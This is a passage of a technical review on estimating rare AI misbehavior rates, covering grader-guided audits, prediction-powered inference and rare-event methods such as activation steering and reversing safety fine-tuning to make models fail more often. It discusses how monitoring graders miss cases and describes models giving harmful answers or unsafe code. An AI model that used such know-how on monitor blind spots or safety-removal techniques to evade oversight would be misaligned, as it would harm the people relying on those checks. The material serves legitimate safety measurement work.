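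Reviews provide little information to guide adaptive allocation when one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is bad. In the running example, reviewers would almost certainly use up the budget before finding a missed case, and the prior would determine how much of the budget went to the unflagged stratum.

Guessing the rates openly is simpler. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, divided Reddit comments into ten strata by classifier score and assumed that the rate of political comments in each was the midpoint of its score range. In non-political forums, the fifth stratum had an assumed rate of 45%, but only 5.7% of its comments were political. The bad guess made the allocation less efficient without biasing the stratum estimates. About 6,750 of the 8,000 labels went to the lower half of the score range, which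 held 86% of the comments.

For misbehavior, the developer mainly has to guess how many cases the grader misses. In the running example, 77% of the audits go to unflagged traffic if the developer assumes 90% sensitivity, and 91% do if the developer assumes 50%. The allocation doesn't depend much on the guess, so a developer who doubts the grader can plan for 50% sensitivity with little downside.

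### A minimum audit rate everywhere

A conversation with no chance of selection can't contribute to the estimate, and one with a tiny chance gets a very large weight if it is selected. Both are reasons to set a minimum audit rate for all traffic, including conversations the grader failed to score. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues fill in missing scores, for example with the day's median, so that new content can still be selected.

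Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, build the minimum into an adaptive method called ATLAS. They set the chance that the next audit comes from stratum $h$ to

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{M_h}{\sum_k M_k} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{M_h\hat\sigma_h}{\sum_k M_k\hat\sigma_k}$$

where $M_h$ is the number of unaudited records left in the stratum and $\hat\sigma_h$ is the predicted standard deviation of their labels. The second term approximates Neyman allocation, and the first reserves a share $\varepsilon$ of the audits for random checks of everything that remains. As long as the algorithm fixes these chances before each label arrives, the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are.

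In a test on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, ATLAS used an interval that remains valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. It needed a median of 603 expert reviews to estimate the share of wrong species labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with a similar guarantee. Two percentage points is 200 times the prevalence in the running example, so the absolute review counts don't apply there.

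*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a similar minimum for use during training. An expensive judge reviews every answer that a cheaper auditor flags, plus a random share $\rho$ of the rest, and the estimator weights each verdict by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Every answer therefore has at least a probability $\rho$ of being reviewed, whatever the auditor flags, and no weight can exceed $1/\rho$. If the developer in the running example drew 500 of the 2,000 audits at random from all traffic, no audited conversation could count as more than 2,000 conversations.

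### Using one audit for several behaviors

As in a plain random audit, a reviewer can check each conversation for several behaviors at once. The weights are based on each conversation's probability of being included in the sample, so the same weights give an unbiased estimate for any behavior the reviewer records.

The precision may be lower for the additional behaviors. Suppose harassment also occurs in 100 of the million conversations but is unrelated to the grader's flags for lying. With the Neyman allocation of 463 flagged and 1,537 unflagged audits, the estimated count of harassment cases would have a standard error of 252, compared with 223 from a random sample. The increase is modest because most of the audits are a random sample of unflagged traffic. An equal split would raise the standard error to 313.

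The developer could instead run a separate grader for each behavior and split the budget among them. If two independent draws select a conversation with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, its inclusion probability is $1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)$, and the developer uses that figure for both behaviors. Readers then have to check every selected conversation for both behaviors, whichever grader selected it. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimum quotas for groups that matter in their own right, since the best allocation for an overall average may leave those groups with few audits.

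### Pinterest's system and its language-model labels

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling for its daily measurements. Because these count views, an item's views matter as well as its risk score. Dobi and colleagues give an item with $C$ views and score $s$ the sampling weight

$$w = C^{\nu}(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon)$$

and divide by the resulting selection probability when they compute the rate. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps items with very low scores in the running, and the exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sample favors high scores. In production, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

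A sample with more violations doesn't always give a better estimate. In a simulation with a true rate of about 0.5%, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. At $\gamma = 4$, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$ because a few low-scoring items carried extreme weights. The team therefore recommends the smallest $\gamma$ that yields enough positives. Making the scores much less informative widened the interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate, as the theory predicts for a worse grader.

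At Pinterest, however, a language model labels nearly all of the sampled items. People check a random subsample and maintain reference sets, and the model must pass a test on these sets before Pinterest launches a metric. Using a model makes it affordable to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, far more than people could review.

It also changes what the system estimates. The weights still correct for uneven selection, but the result is now an unbiased estimate of the share that the language model would flag if it labeled everything, which is the same quantity as a raw grader count. More labels narrow the interval around this number but don't bring it closer to the true rate.

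If a language model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% replaced the people who read 1,000 unflagged conversations in the running example, it would wrongly label about one conversation as bad. That error would add 990 bad conversations to the estimate. A human reviewer's mistake in this stratum would change the estimate by the same amount.

Pinterest applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and otherwise reports the uncorrected rate. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, that threshold is about one false positive in 100,000 innocent items. To show that the labeler stays below it, people would have to check about 300,000 innocent items and find no false positives. The rule is easier to apply to common violations, but Pinterest keeps its rates confidential.

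A second Pinterest system relies even more heavily on the language model's labels, treating them as the truth. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, use the daily labeled sample to estimate the rate in each range of risk scores, then reuse those rates in about 100 product experiments a day. In about 300 checks, the 95% interval from the reused rates contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time. The two usually agree, but the checks did not test whether the language model agrees with people. Reusing the rates also means assuming, again, that the calibration curve is fixed. When one experiment filtered out high-scoring items in two categories, fresh language-model labels showed prevalence falling by 19% and 24%, while the reused rates implied drops of 27% and 36%.

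## Combining grader labels on everything with human labels on a sample

Grader-guided sampling uses the grader's scores to pick what people read, then leaves the grader's labels out of the estimate. A developer who already has a million of those labels may want to use them in the estimate too. The labels are biased, but the developer can estimate the average bias from a random sample that people have also labeled, then subtract it. With a good enough grader, the result varies less than an estimate from the human labels alone.

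### Two-phase sampling

Jerzy Neyman described the general design, called two-phase or double sampling, in 1938. Researchers take a cheap measurement on a large group and an expensive one on a subsample, then use the relation between the two to improve the estimate. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein worked out the developer's case, in which the data are yes-or-no and the cheap measurement is sometimes wrong.

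Let $g_i$ be 1 if the grader flags conversation $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the human verdict. People read a random set $A$ of $n$ conversations. The difference estimator adds the average human-minus-grader error in that sample to the grader's flag rate in all $N$ conversations:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in A}(y_i - g_i)$$

The grader's average error in a random sample differs from its average error in all the traffic only by chance, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is. The method doesn't require measuring the grader's sensitivity or false-positive rate separately.

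In the running example, suppose people read 2,000 random conversations and find nothing bad, but the grader flagged 20 of them. The average error is −1%. Adding it to the flag rate of 1.0089% gives 0.0089%, or 89 bad conversations per million, which is close to the truth. But a random sample could easily contain 25 flags, and the estimate would be −2,411 per million. Each additional false flag in the sample lowers the estimate by 500 per million.

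The regression estimator limits this damage by giving the grader's labels a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi_\lambda = \bar y_A + \lambda\,(\bar g - \bar g_A)$$

Here $\bar y_A$ is the share of sampled conversations that are bad, $\bar g_A$ is the share of sampled conversations that the grader flagged, and $\bar g$ is the share it flagged in all the traffic. If the grader flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the traffic, the sample probably contains too many bad conversations, and the second term adjusts for that. A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader.

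### Prediction-powered inference and its tuning weight

Machine learning researchers know the difference estimator as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, acknowledge that their estimator of a mean is the one from survey sampling. They extended the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and applied it to predictions from any machine learning system. Their 95% interval for a mean is

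$$\hat\pi \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}$ is the variance of the grader's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_g$ the variance of its labels. The second term drops out if the grader has read all the traffic the developer wants to describe.

The method assumes nothing about the grader's accuracy, but it requires the human sample to come from the same traffic as the grader's labels. The grader must also be independent of the human sample, so a developer who revises the rubric after seeing the audits can't use those audits to correct the revised grader.

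PPI with a weight of 1 can be worse than ignoring the grader. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore choose the weight that minimizes the variance. For a mean, it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,g)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(g)}$$

This weight is essentially the slope from a regression of human verdicts on grader labels. For yes-or-no labels and a large $N$, it equals the share of flagged conversations that are bad minus the share of unflagged ones that are bad. In the running example it is 0.0089, close to the grader's precision. With this weight, a sample with 25 flags instead of 20 lowers the estimate by about 22 conversations rather than 2,500.

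Analysts estimate the weight from the same audits. In large samples, the tuned estimator is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. However, 82% of random audits in the running example contain no bad conversations. In those audits, the estimated covariance is zero, so the weight is zero, and the method returns an estimate of 0% with an interval of zero width.

### Sensitivity times precision

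The best weight leaves a variance of $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and grader labels. The squared correlation is therefore the share of the variance that the grader can remove. With prevalence $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and flag rate $r$, the covariance is $\pi(s-r)$, so

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\pi^2(s-r)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)\,r(1-r)}$$

When misbehavior and flags are both rare, $1-\pi$ and $1-r$ are close to 1, and $s-r$ is close to $s$. This leaves

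$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{\pi s^2}{r} = s \times \frac{s\pi}{r} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{precision}$$

In the running example, 90% times 0.9% is 0.8%, so a million grader labels improve the estimate about as much as 16 extra human audits would. The estimate from a random sample is uncertain because the sample may contain too many or too few bad conversations, and counting the flags in the sample gives very little indication of which when 99% of them are false.

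The table shows how the result depends on the false-positive rate. The last two columns give standard errors in conversations per million. The standard error from the human labels alone is 223 per million.

| False-positive rate | Precision | Best cut in variance | Untuned PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2,224 | 222 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7% | 710 | 215 |
| 0.01% | 47% | 43% | 234 | 169 |

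At a false-positive rate of 1%, untuned PPI has about 100 times the variance of an estimate that ignores the grader. For a rare behavior, untuned PPI reduces variance only if the grader's precision exceeds 50%. Without the grader, the variance depends on the number of bad conversations (true flags plus missed cases), while with untuned PPI it depends on the number of grader errors (false flags plus missed cases). Missed cases count in both, so untuned PPI has the smaller variance only when true flags outnumber false ones.

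As with raw counts, giving up some sensitivity for fewer false positives is worthwhile. A grader that catches only half of the cases but wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 innocent conversations has a precision of 83%, so the best cut is 42%. That is nearly as large as the cut in the last row of the table, even though this grader misses five times as many cases as the one in that row.

A different formula won't get around this limit. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels and randomly chosen audits, no standard estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than tuned PPI. Maximum likelihood, which fits the prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate together, has the same variance. A developer who has the grader's scores as well as its flags may do better, because bad conversations may be concentrated at the very top of the score range.

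### How it compares with Rogan-Gladen

Chen and colleagues also prove that even untuned PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. The proof assumes that both methods use a random calibration sample from the traffic.

They checked the ranking in simulations with 2,000 units, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The graders had sensitivities and specificities between 60% and 80%. When both were 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. Tuning typically made PPI intervals 35% to 55% narrower. All the corrected methods had roughly the stated coverage, though with few labels the Rogan-Gladen intervals were so wide that they contained the true value more often than stated.

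The simulations used prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they provide no direct evidence about rare behavior. But the variance formulas still apply when samples are large enough. With the error rates in the running example, Rogan-Gladen has 125 times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone, untuned PPI has 99 times, and tuned PPI has 0.99 times. With 2,000 random audits, Rogan-Gladen usually can't be computed, because the sample usually contains no bad conversations from which to estimate sensitivity.

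PPI needs a new human-labeled sample from each new model's traffic, while Rogan-Gladen can reuse old error rates. For a rare behavior, the new sample is worth collecting, because even a small change in the false-positive rate would make the Rogan-Gladen estimate badly wrong.

### Stratified prediction-powered inference

A grader may be reliable on some conversations and poor on others, so a single weight for everything can be a bad compromise. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply the correction within each stratum and then combine the results by size:

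$$\hat\pi = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\left[\bar y_h + \lambda_h\,(\bar g_h - \bar g_{A,h})\right]$$

Each stratum $h$ has its own weight $\lambda_h$ and number of audits. The best allocation is like Neyman's, but uses the standard deviation of what remains after the correction, $y - \lambda_h g$, instead of the standard deviation of the verdicts. Since the standard deviation of $y - \lambda_h g$ isn't known in advance, Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the grader's stated confidence.

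Fisch and colleagues tested the method on whether summaries were faithful to their sources, whether cited documents supported the answers to questions, and whether galaxies were spiral. They divided each dataset into ten strata by the grader's score. In the best cases, the intervals were 20%, 30% and 35% narrower than those from human labels alone, compared with 10%, 20% and 25% for PPI++. The method can't increase the large-sample variance if the number of audits in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size. They caution that their coverage guarantee also holds only in large samples.

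For the running example, the natural strata are flagged and unflagged conversations. Every conversation in a stratum then has the same grader label, so $\bar g_h$ equals $\bar g_{A,h}$ and the correction is zero, which leaves the plain stratified estimate from the previous section. Tuned PPI on a random sample is nearly the same, because it amounts to measuring the rate separately in flagged and unflagged audits and weighting the two rates by stratum size. Its standard error is 222, the same as for stratified sampling in proportion to size.

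Correcting for any remaining score differences within the flagged stratum would achieve little. If the higher-scoring half of the flagged conversations contained 80 of the 90 cases, a correction based on which half a conversation was in would reduce the variance within that stratum by only about 0.5%. Changing from proportional to Neyman allocation reduces the variance of the whole estimate by 83%.

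### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose individual units instead of setting quotas for strata. If conversation $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of human audit, their estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \sum_{i\in A}\frac{y_i-g_i}{q_i}\right]$$

This is the difference estimator with Horvitz-Thompson weights on the errors, and it becomes ordinary PPI if every $q_i$ is the same. The variance is smallest when $q_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the grader's error, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(y_i-g_i)^2]}$. Human labeling is therefore most efficient when it focuses on items the grader is likely to get wrong.

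Zrnic and Candès tested the approach on opinion surveys, census data and protein structures. It needed up to 80% fewer labels than a random sample used without machine learning. The outcomes they measured were common ones, such as approval of a politician's messaging.

The choice of $g_i$ matters much more when the behavior is rare, because nearly every flag is false. If $g_i$ is the raw flag, the optimal rule sends 76% of the audits to flagged conversations just to measure how many are false, and the resulting standard error of 277 is worse than a random sample's. The developer first needs to convert flags into realistic probabilities. In the running example, a conversation has a 0.9% chance of being bad if the grader flagged it and a 0.001% chance if it did not.

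For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès predict the more likely answer and measure uncertainty as $2\min(p_i, 1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the estimated probability. With these probabilities, the prediction is "innocent" for every conversation, so the correction disappears again and leaves the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. For a rare behavior, the uncertainty is proportional to $p_i$, and sampling in proportion to it is no better than sampling uniformly at random. The variance of the estimated count is approximately $\sum_i p_i/q_i$, which equals $N\sum_i p_i/n$ for both $q_i = n/N$ and $q_i = np_i/\sum_j p_j$.

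The remedy is to use $\sqrt{p_i}$, as their formula for the optimal rule implies. They also recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling, in case the grader is confident and wrong, and this fixes most of the problem by itself:

| How the developer chooses 2,000 audits | Standard error |
|---|---|
| At random, using only human labels | 223 |
| Active inference with raw flags as predictions | 277 |
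| In proportion to $p$ | 223 |
| Half in proportion to $p$, half at random | 100 |
| In proportion to $\sqrt{p}$ | 91 |

The best of these only matches Neyman allocation over two strata, because both use the same information. With more detailed scores, choosing conversations individually could do better than two strata, but so could adding strata.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses the risk of unreliable uncertainty estimates. The analyst uses data to choose a sampling rule from a family of rules that all have the same expected budget.

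### Separate gains from sampling and estimation

Stratified PPI and active inference change both which items people read and how analysts combine the labels, so a good result doesn't show which change helped. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the two changes separately on datasets in which every item already had a human label. They hid the labels and revealed only those for the items each method selected.

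Eight of their test configurations compare pairs of responses to see which one people prefer, with Mistral and Qwen models as graders. The other 19 are question-answering systems from the AttributedQA benchmark, each with 1,000 answers, and the team estimates how many of those answers the cited evidence supports. The main budget for human labels was a quarter of the items. As a baseline, the team divided the items into ten bins by grader score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels.

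Stratifying by score made a large difference. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one AttributedQA system. The table shows what further steps did to the baseline's error:

| Additional step | Preference data | AttributedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear correction in each bin | 1.0% to 3.5% lower | 1.5% to 5.3% lower |
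| Audits allocated by the grader's confidence | 7.1% lower to 3.9% higher | 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher |

The first row shows an upper limit on what correction could achieve, because Liu and colleagues calculated the best weights from all the human labels. In practice, analysts must estimate the weights, which adds error. Correction was far more useful without stratification. On the preference data, one fitted linear correction reduced the error by 6% to 38% with no score bins, but changed it by less than 1% with ten. Stratification and correction mostly use the same information, so a team that has done one gains little from the other.

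Changing the allocation could help more, but it can also do harm. In the worst case, the grader gave the top bin scores of nearly 1, although people accepted only 77% of those answers. Because of those scores, the confidence-based rule cut that bin's audits from 25 to 5. Making the graders' probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations. When estimating misbehavior, the equivalent danger is a grader that misreads conversations and confidently labels them innocent.

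The team also tested active inference and its robust version on AttributedQA. The robust version beat the same procedure with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems. But it beat the stratified baseline for only four systems, and ordinary active inference beat that baseline for seven. Published gains over random sampling may therefore disappear when the baseline is simple stratification.

A smaller average error didn't always lead to better decisions. Confidence-based allocation improved the estimates for 13 of the 19 systems but picked the best system less often than proportional allocation did (97.2% of trials versus 99.1%). Adaptive allocation can also make confidence intervals too narrow.

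Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bins. This suits the common outcomes they study, but for a rare behavior it barely improves on a random sample. The finding that correction adds little after stratification should also hold for rare behavior, because the algebra leads to the same conclusion.

### Direct auditing and judge calibration

Choi and colleagues asked whether a team should use its human labels to audit a model's answers or to measure a grader's error rates. They divided the number of labels a random audit needs by the number that Rogan-Gladen correction needs for the same precision. If the ratio is above 1, the correction needs fewer human labels than the audit.

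They calculated this ratio for eight models, each graded by the other seven, using 413,562 judgments on MMLU-Pro. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, where 89% of GPT-5.5's verdicts were correct. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were correct, but the ratio was only 0.25, so calibration would have taken four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 usually answered correctly, so a grader could agree with the answer key most of the time just by accepting its answers.

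Running the grader also costs money. For the six pairs with a ratio above 1, using the grader saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. These figures leave out the cost of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for calibration, which would be the largest cost for a rare behavior.

This is strong evidence against Rogan-Gladen correction but weaker evidence against grader labels in general, because Choi and colleagues did not include tuned PPI in the comparison. For the running example, tuned PPI's ratio would be 1.008, so the grader's labels would do no harm but would save almost nothing.

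### When to prefer plain stratified audits

A team that can still choose which conversations people read should use a stratified audit without any correction, even if its grader is very good. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.01%, the running example has only 190 flags. People could read all of them and spend the other 1,810 audits on unflagged conversations, which would give a standard error of 74. With the same grader, tuned PPI on 2,000 random audits has a standard error of 169. Both figures assume that the grader misses only ten cases, which neither design can confirm.

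The plain stratified estimate is also easier to check, because a reader needs only the size of each stratum and the number of audits and cases found in it. The estimate has no fitted weight that a handful of positives could distort.

Correction makes more sense when the human sample already exists. A company might read 2,000 random conversations a month to look for many behaviors at once, and it can't stratify that sample for every behavior. It can still apply tuned PPI afterwards, with a separate grader for each behavior, and this is worth doing where the product of the grader's sensitivity and precision is high. If a behavior occurred in 5% of conversations, the grader from the running example would have a precision of 83%, and the correction would cut the variance by 73%. For the behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the correction would reduce the variance so little that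 the company could skip it.

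## Estimating rates too low for traffic samples to reach

Every method so far requires the traffic sample to contain some bad conversations. If a behavior occurs once in a million conversations, estimating its rate to within plus or minus 50% takes about 15 million conversations. Even the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations that Williams and colleagues studied would probably contain one case or none.

For behaviors rarer than about one in several hundred thousand, some researchers make the model fail more often instead of searching traffic. They do this in a way that lets them calculate how much each response's probability changed, then correct the estimated rate for that change. Grader-guided sampling uses a similar correction, but it can only draw from existing conversations.

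Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, stated the problem formally. Given a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a yes-or-no property $C$ of outputs, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

when random sampling would almost never produce a case. They tested small models on random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, from one in a billion to one in 100,000, came from 4.3 billion samples per input distribution, while each method got only 65,536 model calls. Searching for inputs that trigger the output, then correcting for the search, worked best overall. But a search that finds no such input gives an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*,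 found that this often happens with the rarest outputs. They argue that a safety audit may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton varied the input and kept the model's output deterministic. Most later work fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in the response.

### Importance sampling

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $x$ to a prompt, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a distorted version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the response is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

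$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The second form is an average over the distorted model's responses, so a researcher can draw $k$ responses from that model and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ is the likelihood-ratio weight. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The researcher can therefore run both models over the same text and divide one response probability by the other. The estimate is unbiased as long as the distorted model can produce every failure that the original can.

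Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in a million responses, and a distorted version of the model fails 10% of the time. If every failure is 100,000 times as likely under the distorted model, each failure gets a weight of 0.00001. About 100 of 1,000 responses from the distorted model will be failures, and their weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated rate of about one in a million, with a standard error of about 9.5% of that rate. Direct sampling would need about 111 million responses to be as precise.

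The distortion rarely affects all failures equally, though. Suppose there are two kinds of failure, and the distorted model produces one far more readily than the other:

| Kind of failure | Original model | Distorted model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 per million | 10% | 0.000005 |
| B | 0.5 per million | 0.01% | 0.005 |

About 90% of batches of 1,000 contain no B, and their estimates average 0.5 per million, half the true rate. A typical 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.6, because these batches contain no evidence of B. In the other batches, each B adds 5 per million, so the estimate is more than five times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, but most users would get an estimate that is too low, with an interval that excludes the true rate.

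Long responses make the weights less stable, because small differences multiply. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, then over 1,000 tokens weights would commonly be 24 times higher or lower than the typical weight.

### Steering a model toward failure

Angell and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that every later token has a probability ratio of exactly 1. They choose the settings with a labeled pilot on 10% of the prompts.

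Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely response, but it answered 74% harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 random responses to each. For most requests, 1,000 steered responses gave roughly the same estimate of the probability of a harmful answer as 10,000 unsteered ones. Overall, they estimate that steering reduces the number of responses needed by a factor of 10 to 20.

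This is good evidence for probabilities above about one in 1,000. At one in 10,000, the direct count would contain one failure on average, and the comparison leaves out requests for which the count found no failures. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4. No direct count supports a figure that small, and a batch that missed the main kind of failure could easily produce such a low estimate.

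### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a developer's own safety training as the source of distortion. They take a model before and after fine-tuning that made a failure rarer, and reverse the change. If $P_0$ gives the token probabilities before fine-tuning and $P_{-1}$ those after it, the amplified model is

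$$\log P_\alpha = \log P_0 + \alpha\,(\log P_0 - \log P_{-1}) - \text{constant}$$

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values should make failures more common.

The method first scans different values of $\alpha$ without labels, measuring how far the amplified model's responses drift from the original's. This locates a point where failures should be common but not yet close to 100%. A single labeled batch of 1,024 responses at that point, $\alpha^*$, gives a failure rate $\hat P_*$. The same failures also show how fast the logarithm of the rate is changing, because this slope equals the average rate of change in the failures' own log-probabilities. With an estimated slope $\hat s$, the method follows a straight line back to the target model at $\beta$:

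$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}$$

In one case, Qwen3-8B had learned to compare secret tokens safely, but 124 of 1,024 amplified responses at $\alpha = 4.5$ used an unsafe comparison. If the slope were 1.7, the fine-tuned model's rate would be about one in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of 2.5.

Across 41 targets, 37 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Twenty-nine targets were short code expressions whose failures take a single form. Importance sampling was slightly more accurate on these, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19 compared with 1.36, but it needed about four times as many labels.

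The other 12 targets were longer functions that can fail in several ways. The table shows five of them, with each estimate as a multiple of the direct rate. "Overlap" is the share of directly sampled failures whose exact program also appeared in the amplified batch.

| Direct rate per 100,000 | Overlap | ALE's straight line | Importance sampling, same batch | Importance sampling, labeled pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
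| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |

Importance sampling was more accurate than the straight-line estimate when the overlap was high, but when the overlap was low it could be wrong by a factor of 77, with a 95% interval whose upper end was 2% of the direct rate. An auditor can't tell whether the overlap is high or low, because measuring it requires the direct sample that the method is meant to replace. However, the two estimates come from the same batch, so a large gap between them is a useful warning.

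Stronger amplification can make estimates worse. When Reichherzer and colleagues raised $\alpha$ by 3, importance sampling's median error was still only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a slightly lower $\alpha$, a single response had supplied 99% of the corresponding estimate, and the new batch didn't include that response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in a method that perturbs the model's weights to make failures common, where optimization can concentrate on a few failures that are easy to find.

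These results cover one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code. The importance-sampling comparison also used ALE's amplification method, and activation steering might have reached some of the missing failures.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Another approach leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and spends more computation on responses that seem to be heading toward failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method from molecular simulation. Suppose 1,000 half-written responses each have a weight of 0.001, and ten look likely to fail. The algorithm could replace those ten with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and thin the other 990 to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. Each group's total weight stays the same. The model then continues writing, and the process repeats. The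 final estimate is the total weight of the responses that fail, and it is unbiased no matter how poorly the algorithm predicts which responses will fail.

The main test used a small story-writing model. In a direct sample of about a million of its stories, about 1.24 in 100,000 were toxic. One version of the method, using 14,336 samples per run, gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs. The close match is partly luck, since the direct rate comes from only 13 toxic stories. The standard deviation across runs was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself.

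That makes Weighted Ensemble about twice as efficient as direct sampling. It was less efficient than direct sampling when it grouped responses only by their toxicity so far, so the better versions used the model's internal activations early on. The steered-proposal method had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000 in the same test, which implies it needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling. The large savings that Angell and colleagues report therefore depend on finding a good distortion for the particular model and behavior.

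Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. In three categories, the errors were 14% to 26%, but the failure probabilities were 0.25% to 3.8%, high enough to measure by direct sampling.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when a developer later broadens the definition of misbehavior. The team lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the old Weighted Ensemble samples were then off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from the old steered samples were 58% too low because the steering had targeted only the original failures.

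Related methods can estimate even lower rates. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the endings of a small model's stories to find ones that were unusually hard to read. This let them estimate probabilities orders of magnitude below what 4.2 million direct samples could measure. In some of the rarest ranges, doubling the length of the run changed the estimate by nearly 100%, so they trust only the order of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) splits a small probability into a product of larger ones, using a method that works on models whose internals are hidden. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance.

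### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

The methods above estimate the risk of a given prompt, but a deployed model will receive many prompts that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of them will be. They measure the failure probability $p$ of each test prompt and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the riskiest prompts

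$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi + b$$

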